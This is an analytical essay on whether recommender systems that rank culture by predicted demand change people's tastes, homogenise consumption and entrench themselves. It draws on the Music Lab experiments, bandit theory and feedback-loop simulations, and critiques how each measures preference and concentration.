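# Whether systems that allocate culture by predicted demand shape taste and entrench themselves

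## How a system that predicts demand learns from the taste it supplies

Streaming services, video apps and online shops carry far more songs, films and clips than anyone could look through, so each person comes across only a selection. Radio programmers, shop buyers and reviewers used to make much of this selection, partly from their own judgement and partly from sales figures. Recommenders now make a large part of it. A recommender is software that ranks items for each user by the predicted chance that the user will choose them, or by the predicted value of that choice. This is one form of allocation by predicted demand, which means using a forecast of what people will choose to decide which cultural goods to show, promote or fund.

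The scale is considerable. Netflix's recommender drives about 80% of viewing on the service, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, a study by Netflix's own researchers, and viewing came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. (The percentage goes back to an article of 2015, so it is a good deal older than the hours.)

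A recommender's predictions affect the demand they predict. They determine what people see, people choose largely from what they see, and those choices become the data for the next predictions. Critics suspect that this feedback loop changes what people want, makes different people's consumption more alike (homogenisation) and makes the system harder to replace (entrenchment). This is hard to test, partly because changes in what people are shown, what they consume and what they want are distinct, and writers on the subject often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

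### From a choice to a forecast and back

The loop starts when a service logs what each person plays, how long they watch and what they rate. It uses the log to estimate an appeal score for every item and every user, ranks the items by score and shows the user the top of the list. The user picks something, from the list or from elsewhere, and the service logs that too. The service periodically retrains, re-estimating the scores with the new choices included, and builds the next list from the new scores. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly these steps in simulations where a recommender retrains on choices it has influenced.

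At Netflix, one algorithm chooses and orders the rows of the homepage, and others order the titles within each row. Training gives weight to plays, play duration and thumbs up or down, which the company uses to estimate whether a member will keep subscribing. Retraining can be very quick. *TWIN* (2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in which each interaction enters training in under eight minutes and the live model receives new parameters every five minutes. *Monolith* (2022) describes a similar system at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok.

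The most common methods for estimating appeal use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of other people with overlapping histories. If many listeners who play two particular singers also play a third, the system will recommend the third to a listener who has played only the first two. It needs only a log of who played what, not a description of the music.

A recommender needs data about how people respond to an item, and obscure titles generate little of it. This leads to popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend items that already have much data. The remedy is exploration, which means showing users items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. Some of these items will disappoint current users, and the benefit goes mostly to later ones.

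Many of these methods also assume that taste does not change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, treats the table of who likes what as fixed over time. If recommendations do change taste, such a system cannot represent the change, and its designers will see only that people's choices have come to fit the model.

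### Four links from exposure to entrenchment

The argument that such systems entrench themselves is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. What people are shown changes what they consume.
2. What they consume changes what they want.
3. Their changed wants or habits raise the system's measured success, or people's reliance on it.
4. That success keeps the system in use even when something better exists.

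The gap between the first link and the second is the gap between consumption and preference. Consumption is what a service records a person playing, watching or buying. A preference is what the person would choose or value given a fair look at the alternatives, and researchers can only infer it. The model in Aridor and colleagues' study makes the difference easy to see. Each title $j$ gives viewer $i$ some true utility $U_{ij}$, but the choice depends on

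$$V_{ij} = U_{ij} + b \cdot \mathbb{1}\{j \text{ recommended}\},$$

where $b$ is a bonus for being recommended, mainly because a recommendation saves the trouble of searching. Suppose a viewer would get 5 units from one film and 6 from another, and $b$ is 2. Recommend the first and its total rises to 7, so the viewer plays it, while still preferring the second. Consumption has moved and $U$ has not.

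The third link is hard to test because success and reliance also rise when a recommender simply gets better. Aridor and colleagues measure, among other things, the share of first plays in a session that come from recommendations. In their model, this share grows as the system matches viewers to titles more accurately. The same growth could also be taken as support for the third link, so the share cannot be used to distinguish entrenchment from better recommendations.

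A title or style, a company, or the whole practice of allocating by prediction may become entrenched, and one can do so without the others. If a new video app with a more accurate recommender took an older company's audience, that would be evidence against the entrenchment of companies and, if anything, evidence for the entrenchment of the practice. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which entrenchment persists even though a better alternative exists, so showing it requires identifying that alternative.

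### Two songs

A service can misjudge demand before taste changes at all. In an example with invented numbers, song A pleases 60% of listeners and song B pleases 70%, but when the service first tries each song on a few people, A scores 60% and B only 40%. With samples of five listeners, about 16% of songs as appealing as B would score 40% or lower by chance.

Now suppose the system never explores. It plays A to everyone because it predicts that A will please 60% of listeners and B only 40%. A does please 60%, so that forecast is exact. Nobody hears B, so the system never gets the data to correct its forecast for B. In each round the service pleases 60% of listeners when it could have pleased 70%. Listeners' tastes stay the same throughout. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the system's predictions fit all the data it produces but its untested beliefs are wrong.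 *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) applies the idea to music, with a formal model in which listeners need repeated hearings before they warm to an unfamiliar style.

The first version of the story is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown payoff and sees the payoff only of the option chosen. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) proves that a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the option with the best current estimate, can get stuck forever on an inferior option exactly when a "decoy" exists. A decoy is an alternative set of payoffs, allowed by the algorithm's assumptions, that is right about the inferior option and makes it look best. If the truth is "A 60%, B 70%", then "A 60%, B 40%" is a decoy, because nothing in A's results contradicts it.

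The theorem also shows when greedy selection is harmless. If the system knew in advance that the two songs' appeals add up to 130%, it could work out B's 70% from A's 60% without anyone playing B. Variety among users can also help, because a system that serves very different people ends up trying different things on them, but this is guaranteed only under fairly strong assumptions about how appeal depends on the user. The proof establishes only that the trap has some positive probability, which may be very small.

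Some listeners would find song B for themselves, but the group could still abandon it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of people who each make a short run of choices, can experiment within that run, and see the results of everyone before them. For any fixed length of run, the group has a positive probability of permanently giving up on the better option in every instance of the problem. The model is simple, with two options and complete sharing of results. But the people in it choose without a recommender, so word of mouth and published reviews could also lead listeners to abandon song B. Whether recommenders make the problem worse than it was under those older arrangements is an empirical question.

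The second version of the story changes one assumption. Each round of exposure now raises A's appeal by one point, because people grow fond of what they hear often. After ten rounds A has caught up with B, and after eleven it pleases 71%, so A really is the more popular song, as the system wrongly predicted at the start. The 40% estimate for B is still wrong, but it no longer misleads anyone about which song to play. The yearly figures would look excellent. Yet if B also gains a point per hearing, playing B for the same eleven rounds would have brought it to 81%, so the listeners are content but less pleased than they could have been.

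Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, name the two mechanisms separately. In a machine-learning model feedback loop, a decision determines which data exist, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. Song B's missing data are an example. In an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person, which is how song A's appeal grows. Both loops may run at once on a real platform.

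### What a record of choices leaves out

The logs of the two versions differ only in A's approval, which stays at 60% in the first and climbs to 71% in the second. The climb doesn't prove that listeners' taste changed, because it could have other causes. If A pleases 60 of 100 listeners and 15 of the other 40 cancel their subscriptions, A then pleases 60 of the remaining 85, or 71%, though nobody has changed their mind. Pagan and colleagues describe the same pattern in voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them and so drop out of the training data. A's approval among those who hear it would also rise if the system learned which listeners dislike A and played it to them less often.

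Following individual users through the log removes the problem of users who leave, but it doesn't show whether someone who has played A every day for a month loved it from the start or came to love it by playing it. Economists have worked on this question for decades with shopping data. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) studies 8,100 American households and their 47,933 soft drink purchases in 2019. Households tend to buy the same drink again, and the model includes both each household's lasting taste for each product and a separate effect of having bought that product last time. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) similarly tries to separate the effects of lasting taste and the last purchase on brand loyalty.

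Cultural platforms are a harder case than supermarkets because a recommender chooses options to suit each user, while a shop offers nearly the same drinks to every customer. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that choice models trained on such tailored data can mispredict what people would choose from other options. Ratings have the same problem. People rate only the films they have seen, so ratings data mix up which films people came across with which ones they like, as *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) argues. The data may even reveal less about taste as a system improves. In the model in *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), users reveal their taste mainly by rejecting recommendations, which they rarely do once the recommendations are moderately good, so the system's learning stalls.

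Some researchers think more can be learned from the log. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, claim that one snapshot of a ratings table, without timing information, can be enough to recover people's intrinsic preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives conditions under which a person's initial preferences can be worked out from their reactions, even while recommendations are shifting them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model on past choices to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes. Each result depends on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, which supply information the log lacks. If A and B fit the assumed pattern, the method will tell the two versions apart, but no one can determine from the log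 alone whether they fit it.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Random assignment ensures that what people are shown doesn't depend on what they already like. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns half its listeners to hear eleven rounds of song A and the other half to hear none, then asks everyone about both A and song B. If taste is fixed, both groups would rate A at 60% and B at 70%. If exposure increases liking, the group that heard A would rate it at 71%, while the other group would still rate it at 60%. The eleven-point difference measures the part of preference drift (the change in people's preferences over time) that exposure to A caused.

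Platforms constantly run randomised tests, but seldom this one. Netflix's study used a holdback experiment, which keeps a random group of users on an older version of the system while the others get the changes. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. This design gives good evidence about the first link but little about the cumulative effect of recommendation, because both groups had been through the same years of recommendations before the test began. People in the two groups also talk to each other. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 144 articles, notes that such spillovers can bias the comparison.

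To learn what people prefer and not only what they consume, a researcher has to measure preferences off the platform, by asking people what they like or offering them a choice that the recommender has not arranged. In the two-song test, this means playing both songs to every participant outside the app. Asking people can be unreliable, because they have nothing at stake when they answer and they recall a familiar title more easily than a better one they heard once.

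The third possibility, and the most direct test of reliance, is to switch the recommender off for some users and let them find their own music. If their taste never changed, those who come across B should tend to stay with it, but if they have grown fond of A, they will keep playing it unprompted. Continued play would need careful interpretation, since a saved playlist can keep playing a song long after the listener has stopped liking it. A fall in total listening would show that people had come to depend on the recommender to find music, but not that it had changed what they enjoy.

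### Measuring concentration and similarity

The three statistics that recur in this literature describe what people consumed or what a system showed them, not what they wanted.

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly plays fall across titles. With $n$ titles, $x_i$ plays for title $i$ and an average of $\bar{x}$ plays,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every title gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 when a single title out of many gets them all. Two songs with 90 plays and 10 plays have a Gini of 0.4.

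The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, $\sum_i s_i^2$. For the same two songs it is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, compared with 0.5 if they had split the plays equally.

The HHI and the Gini can disagree because the HHI squares each title's share, which gives most of the weight to the biggest hits, while the Gini responds to every title in the catalogue. If a catalogue has two songs with 90% and 10% of plays, adding two songs that nobody plays raises the Gini from 0.4 to 0.7 but leaves the HHI at 0.82. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that if Netflix went back from its current recommender to matrix factorisation, the HHI of viewing would rise by 37.5% and the Gini by 1.1%. Going back to a plain popularity ranking would raise the HHI by 42.5% and lower the Gini by 0.1%.

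Researchers also use the Gini coefficient to measure individual diversity (how varied one person's consumption is), but it can mislead. Barlacchi and colleagues compute it over only the items a person has consumed, so a listener who plays one song all month scores 0, the same as a listener who divides the month evenly among fifty songs.

The Jaccard similarity of two people is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. If one listener has played songs 1, 2 and 3 and another has played songs 2, 3 and 4, they share two songs out of four and their similarity is 0.5. The average over all pairs of users is a measure of homogenisation, but it can rise while individual diversity also rises. Suppose one listener plays only jazz and another plays only metal, and both start to split their time evenly between the two. Each listener's choices become more varied,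 and their similarity by genre goes from 0 to 1. Collective diversity, which is how widely the whole population's consumption is spread over the catalogue, does not change.

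## The Music Lab experiment: popularity rankings that made their own hits

In 2004 researchers at Columbia University opened a website called Music Lab, where visitors could hear and download free songs by unknown bands. They wanted to know why hits do so much better than ordinary songs when experts so often fail to predict them. They suspected that people were following one another's choices (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). Sales records can't settle this, because each song is released only once and nobody sees how it would have done on a second try. On their own website, the researchers could release the same songs several times.

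### Eight worlds and a control group

The experiment used 48 songs from a site where bands posted their own music, leaving out any band that already had much of a following. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for American teenagers. Each saw a menu of band names and song titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars and then decided whether to download it. They could repeat this as often as they liked, but the median participant played one song and downloaded none.

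A fifth of the participants saw only the names, in random order. Because nobody in this independent condition knew what anyone else had chosen, the researchers used a song's share of downloads there as the measure of its quality. (They later called it "appeal", since popularity isn't necessarily the same as quality.) The other participants each entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Assignment to the worlds was random and every world started with zero downloads, so any large difference between them had to come from their early history.

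The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant, with their download counts beside them. In the second, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

The second version is about the simplest way to allocate by past demand. The site sorts the songs by download count and shows everyone in a world the same list, without profiling visitors' tastes or training a model. The ordering is still a crude forecast that the next visitor will want what earlier visitors wanted, and each visitor's downloads change the list for the next. Unlike song B in the two-song example, an unpopular song never disappears, because anyone can still find it by scrolling to the bottom of the list of 48.

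### What the counts did

Participants followed the counts, and followed them much more closely when the songs were listed in order of popularity. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants who saw the songs in a grid had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was currently most popular and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. When the songs were in a sorted column, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. This is direct evidence for the first link, that what people are shown affects what they consume.

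The table shows the effect on the songs' success. The Gini ranges come from Salganik and Watts, and the other figures come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and in another, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. For the independent condition, they compared two random halves of the participants.

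| | Grid in random order | Column sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent condition | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average gap in share, independent condition | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gap in share, between worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 percentage points is large.

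The result for inequality is very solid. Every world in both versions was more unequal than its independent condition, and the least unequal world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world with a grid. The result for unpredictability is a little weaker than the original paper suggests. Success clearly became less predictable in each version when participants could see the counts, but the further rise in unpredictability of about 50% between the grid and the sorted column narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), as Salganik and Watts acknowledged in 2009. Participants also were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and 36% were female in the first compared with 74% in the second.

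The sorted version also changed two things at once, because a popular song had both a high count and a place at the top of the page. Krumme and colleagues found that people clicked more on songs near the top even in the independent condition, where the order was random and there were no counts. Some of what looks like people copying each other may therefore be people starting at the top of a list. This effect still matters for recommenders, because they control the position of what they show.

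The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Still, the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds in the sorted version, as van de Rijt (2019) noted when he re-examined the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. The best songs varied most in the size of their success, while middling songs varied most in rank.

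Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. The inequality was about the same as before, but the worlds differed less from each other. These participants played about twice as many songs each (7.2 on average, versus 3.5), and Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra exploration kept good songs from being missed. That explanation is plausible, but with only two worlds to compare, it is still a guess. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a conceptual replication using AI-generated images, so the pattern isn't limited to music.

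### Turning the chart upside down

In these experiments the counts were true, so a song with many downloads might simply have been good. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, removed this ambiguity by falsifying the counts. In two worlds they let downloads build up and then inverted the chart. The most popular song got the position and count of the least popular, the second most popular got those of the 47th, and so on. The study had 12,207 participants.

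For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. Popularity also matched quality less closely than under a true chart, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

The fall in downloads complicates the argument for entrenchment. The false chart sent people to weaker songs, which they were less inclined to keep, so the site did worse by its own measure of success. A service that misdirects its users may therefore hurt its own results, contrary to what the third link requires. But Salganik and Watts could see the loss because they had a comparison group with a true chart. A service that had shown everyone the same misleading chart from the start would have had no such comparison.

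### Did anyone's taste change?

Krumme and colleagues argue that other people's choices affected which songs listeners played, but not how they judged them. Their model splits each download into two steps. The chance that a listener plays a song depends on its title, position and current download count, while the chance that they then download it depends only on its quality. Simulations of the model come close to the real results, with an average Gini of 0.52 in the sorted version compared with the actual 0.51.

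The evidence that the download counts left people's judgements of the songs unchanged is weaker than it looks. Krumme and colleagues point out that songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded once someone had played them. But they show this for the independent condition, where nobody could see the counts, so it provides little evidence of how the counts affected people's judgement. The simulations fit the results well, which shows that fixed judgements could have produced them, but not that they did.

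The totals also don't show whether the counts changed how much people liked the songs. In the grid version, 30% of plays led to a download in the worlds with counts, compared with 29% in the independent condition. In the sorted version, the figures were 40% and 39%. The difference was larger among the older participants, at 19% and 14%, and their average rating was also higher with counts (2.70 stars against 2.55). A high count may have made a song sound better to them, or the counts may have led them to better songs that they would have liked anyway. Comparing ratings of the same song with a true count and with a false one would separate the two explanations.

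Some evidence from outside music suggests that other people's opinions can change a rating. In a wine tasting by Willer and colleagues (2009), which van de Rijt reanalysed, participants saw invented ratings from four earlier tasters before giving their own. Two of the wines were identical, and 66% of participants favoured the one with the better invented ratings (counting ties as half). When the invented ratings favoured a wine containing vinegar, only 17% of participants favoured it too.

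Even a clear effect on ratings in Music Lab wouldn't be enough to establish the second link, because the experiment measured consumption well but wasn't designed to measure preference drift. Participants rated and downloaded songs during a brief visit, soon after seeing the download counts. Most heard too little for repeated exposure to have any effect, and there was no later session in which they chose without seeing the counts.

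### Whether false popularity fades

Van de Rijt argues that social influence is usually too weak to keep a bad choice on top. Suppose people choose one after another between two options, A and B, and most would choose B if left to themselves. A has an accidental lead, with a share $p$ of past choices. A can keep that share only if

$$P(\text{next person chooses A}) \geq p.$$

An option with 90% of past choices therefore keeps its share only if at least 90% of the next people choose it. If the crowd's example persuades only 60% of them, the option's share falls, later people see a weaker signal, and its lead continues to shrink.

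He found signs of this in the original Music Lab data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking by quality. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid version and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the sorted version. Samples of the same size from the independent condition, where there was no influence to correct, gave 0.79 and 0.75 for the later half. The correction was almost complete in the grid worlds. It was less complete in the sorted worlds, which are closer to how a real service works, and in one of those eight the correlation fell.

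He also reads the inverted chart more optimistically than Salganik and Watts did. The inversion put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the better song gained ground afterwards. Among the later participants, the song moved from first place to last beat the song that replaced it by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. These results are compatible with the finding that most false popularity became real, because a song can win more of the new downloads and still be far behind in the running total. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how long to wait before judging the effect of the inversion.

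For a clearer answer, van de Rijt ran a new experiment long enough for the choices to settle. He gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, including pieces of music, wallpapers and invented election candidates. In the control group, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option, A, over the other, B. He then showed other participants false counts that gave A about 93% of past choices. The first hundred people to see these counts chose A about half the time. Later people chose it less, and B ended up ahead in all seven cases.

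This is strong evidence about people who can see both options, but weaker evidence about people choosing from a catalogue. Someone comparing two wallpapers doesn't need a popularity count to find the second one, whereas Music Lab's visitors used the counts to decide which few of 48 songs to try. Krumme and colleagues think popularity has its effect at that step. Their model also corrects itself much more slowly. When they extended the sorted version from 2,500 plays to 100,000, the average gap between worlds fell only from 1.2 points to 0.8, while the Gini rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Better songs do climb, because more of the people who try them download them, but a new single may not have enough time for this to happen. Krumme told MIT News that a market takes a long time to settle.

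Van de Rijt accepts that limited access could change the outcome, and he tested this in a smaller condition with 550 people. Each person could choose only from what two randomly drawn earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the program recorded A automatically. With A at 93%, about 86% of people would have only A available, and just 13% would see both options. If a share $a$ of the people who do see both choose A, then A's share among the next choices is

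$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - p = p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

A's lead now grows whenever $a$ is above one half. When both options were visible, A needed 93% of the next choices to hold a 93% lead, but here it needs only a bare majority of the few people who get to choose. It won that majority in two of the seven cases, with 54% for an election candidate and 55% for an environmental proposal, but not for the music choice. The worse option locked in both times. Because both majorities were narrow and the sample was small, the drop in the threshold matters more than the exact number of cases.

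Most streaming services fall between these two conditions. A subscriber can search for any title, as Music Lab's visitors could scroll to any song, but the homepage shows only a tiny part of the catalogue. Differences among users may also help an overlooked title get noticed under a personalised recommender, but not under van de Rijt's rule, which uses the same pool of past choices for everyone.

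## Simulations in which a recommender is retrained on its own effects

Music Lab showed everyone in a world the same list during a brief visit, whereas a streaming service builds a different list for each subscriber and retrains on the results for years. Outsiders can seldom study that process directly because the platforms hold the data. Experiments on live services also tend to be short, like Netflix's 60-day test. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach point out in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* that academic tests of recommenders mostly look at isolated points in time. Such tests miss effects that build up with each retraining.

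Many researchers study this with simulations that contain artificial users, a catalogue and a working recommender. They let the users choose, retrain the recommender on those choices and repeat. They can run the same population through two simulated years with recommendations and two without, which no platform can do with real people. But the researchers have to specify how the users choose, and the results can depend heavily on that rule.

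### Users whose tastes the researchers know

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built a simulation that other researchers have since copied and extended. Each item $i$ has a true utility $V_{ui}$ for each user $u$, which never changes. The user knows only part of it, $P_{ui}$, and the recommender knows none of it. In each round, the user consumes the one item with the highest value of

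$$f(\text{rank}_i) \cdot P_{ui}, \qquad f(n) = n^{-0.8}.$$

The factor $f$ represents people's limited attention to items further down a list. It is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth. Suppose the songs in first and tenth place have known utilities of 0.2 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.14, so the user plays the first song, though they would enjoy the tenth far more.

In the published settings, users know roughly 98% of every item's utility, with very little variation, so nearly all their mistakes come from the order of the list. This makes the simulation closer to Music Lab's sorted column than to a world in which people don't know what they would like.

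Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving every round and no user consuming the same item twice. The program mixed new items in with the recommended ones to represent things people find elsewhere. They compared four ordinary recommenders, which used popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, with two artificial ones. The random recommender shuffled the items, and the ideal one ranked them by each user's true utility, which is possible only in a simulation.

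The simulation needed an ideal recommender for comparison because some similarity is harmless. Two jazz fans with perfect recommendations would still play many of the same records. The simulation therefore paired each user with the user the recommender rated as most similar, and measured homogenisation as the pair's Jaccard similarity minus the similarity the same two users would have had under ideal recommendations.

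In one version of the simulation, users saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the recommender trained once and ran for another 50. Similarity between users rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations, then fell back to it. In the other version, the recommender took over after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. Every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. When Chaney and colleagues instead compared users paired at random, the popularity ranking homogenised them most and the recommender based on item descriptions least.

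The users whose utility fell furthest below what the ideal recommender would have given them were generally those who had become most like their neighbours. Homogenisation may have pushed people with unusual tastes into poor choices, as Chaney and colleagues suggest. But a recommender with a poor model of someone's taste would produce both results, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

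The feedback loop's share of the difference between the two versions is also unclear. The repeatedly trained recommender ran for 90 rounds instead of 50 and started with a fifth as much data, while the one trained once could never suggest items released after round 50. Since nobody consumed an item twice, users of the recommender trained once gradually ran out of its best suggestions and had more reason to pick new items, which could make users less alike without any change in the loop. A cleaner test would retrain just as often, but on choices that recommendations hadn't influenced.

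In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues weighted the training data to offset the influence of earlier recommendations, and found that this could raise utility and reduce homogenisation at the same time. They give no figures, but the result suggests that the feedback loop was at least partly responsible for the homogenisation. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) addresses the same problem with methods designed to separate cause from correlation.

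*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source simulation package and uses it to recreate Chaney and colleagues' study from its published description, without the original code. The new version ran 400 trials of each recommender, compared with the ten averaged in the original. The curves weren't identical, but repeated training again homogenised users much more than single training did, and the random recommender again stayed close to the ideal. The main finding is therefore unlikely to be the result of a programming error, but the replication doesn't make the simulated users any more realistic, because both versions share the same assumptions about how people choose.

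Of the 15 earlier simulation studies that Lucherini and colleagues surveyed, 12 used software that their researchers had developed independently, so programming errors were a reasonable worry. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the project, adds that papers in the field define their terms in subtly different ways and that sharing code is not yet the norm.

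### The diversity paradox

Simulations of this kind go back at least to *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), in which Fleder and Hosanagar asked whether recommenders help obscure products or reinforce hits. They combined a mathematical model with simulations that used real recommendation methods, and found that popularity bias can make popular products even more popular. Each person's purchases can become more varied even as the market as a whole becomes more concentrated, which later researchers call the diversity paradox.

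Suppose four listeners each play a different favourite song ten times a week. A recommender suggests a fifth song to all four, and each now splits their plays evenly between the favourite and the new one. Each listener has discovered a song and now plays two instead of one. But the new song has half of all plays, and the Gini coefficient of plays across the five songs has risen from 0.2 to 0.3.

Fleder and Hosanagar stressed that the outcome depends on how the company designs its recommender, and more recent simulations support this. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) tested several recommenders on Amazon purchase data. As simulated shoppers relied more on recommendations, the average individual Gini fell by between 11% and 35%, so the average shopper's purchases became more evenly spread. But for most recommenders,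 collective diversity fell. With LightGCN, which works from the network of users and items, it fell by 28%, and shoppers became 110% more similar to one another.

The exception was NeuMF, a neural network that predicted purchases better than the others. When shoppers relied on it completely, collective diversity was about the same as with no recommendations, and similarity between shoppers fell by up to 33%. One exception can't establish that accuracy preserves variety, and Netflix's field results are more direct evidence on that question. Field experiments also disagree about whether recommendations broaden what individuals consume. The 2025 paper cites one at an online retailer that found the full paradox, and another at Spotify in which recommendations narrowed what individuals heard.

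### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

The newer simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, published in February 2026, add music. They start from real purchases on Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm, a service that logs what its members play. After filtering, the data cover 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items on Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists on Last.fm. The Amazon items appear to be product categories such as coffee, as they were in the 2025 paper, so two shoppers who become more alike in the simulation are buying the same kinds of things, though perhaps not the same brands.

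Barlacchi and colleagues train and test each of eight recommenders on six months of real data, then simulate the next 24 months day by day. Each simulated user is active on the same days as the real person and picks the same number of items. For each pick, the user chooses from a list of 20 recommendations with probability $\eta$, called the adoption rate, and is more likely to take higher-scoring items. Otherwise the user chooses from a set of candidates, of which 40% are popular with everyone that month, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are random items the user has never tried. At the end of each month, the program updates the popularity counts and personal histories and retrains the recommender. In the first year it retrains on all the data so far, and in the second year on the original data and the latest twelve months. They run the simulation five times for each recommender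 at each adoption rate (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1).

On Amazon the effects were large. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini after two years was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. The average similarity between shoppers more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2. In one example with SpectralCF, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

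The changes on Last.fm were much smaller. The collective Gini changed little, and for most recommenders it was highest at intermediate adoption rates. Similarity between listeners rose by 15% at most. ItemKNN, which recommends items that share an audience with the user's past choices, made listeners slightly less alike and brought new listeners to niche artists. Barlacchi and colleagues think the difference comes from the sparser data, since 366 people choosing among 9,254 artists already have little in common. The music result is more relevant to culture, although the data are old (2006 to 2008) and record artists, not songs.

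Retraining may also have contributed less to the Amazon results than it appears. The paper's appendix gives each recommender's item coverage before the simulation starts. Item coverage normally means the share of the catalogue that appears in anyone's recommendations. Coverage was 1.7% for SpectralCF, 4.1% for DCN-V2 and 7.5% for BPR, compared with 39% to 71% for the other five. The three recommenders that homogenised shoppers most therefore already offered the narrowest selections. SpectralCF's 1.7% is about 25 of the 1,448 items. If people bought only those 25, the Gini would be at least 0.98 even if the recommender were never retrained. On Last.fm, where SpectralCF's effect was small, its coverage was 57%, the widest of the eight.

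The researchers varied only how often users followed the recommender. They would need to vary how often it retrains to separate the loop's effect from the ordinary effect of a narrow recommender, but the 2025 paper leaves that to future work. Chaney and colleagues' comparison of single and repeated training is flawed but comes closer to isolating the loop.

### Is the individual gain an illusion?

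At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had a lower individual Gini. The difference was large on Last.fm and small on Amazon, where a few recommenders showed a slight rise at middling rates. This looks like the individual half of the diversity paradox, but Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain in individual variety "illusory", a product of comparing end states. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users month by month, the individual Gini rose throughout at every rate. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what each person consumes.

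That conclusion doesn't follow. They say the Gini rose "for all adoption rates", and the rates they simulated include zero. (The appendix shows separate curves for each recommender only at 0.2 and 0.8.) If "all" includes zero, as the wording implies, then variety also declined among users who never took a recommendation. A recommender that nobody follows can't narrow anyone's choices, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

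The rule for independent choices is one likely cause. Most of the candidates are either generally popular or the user's own favourites, so choices tend to repeat themselves. The formula that scores the candidates also includes the term

$$G_u(t) \cdot \log(1 + s_i(t)),$$

where $s_i$ is the item's popularity and $G_u$ is the user's own Gini. People whose consumption is already concentrated therefore give more weight to popularity, which can concentrate it further. The model has a feedback loop of its own before anyone adds a recommender.

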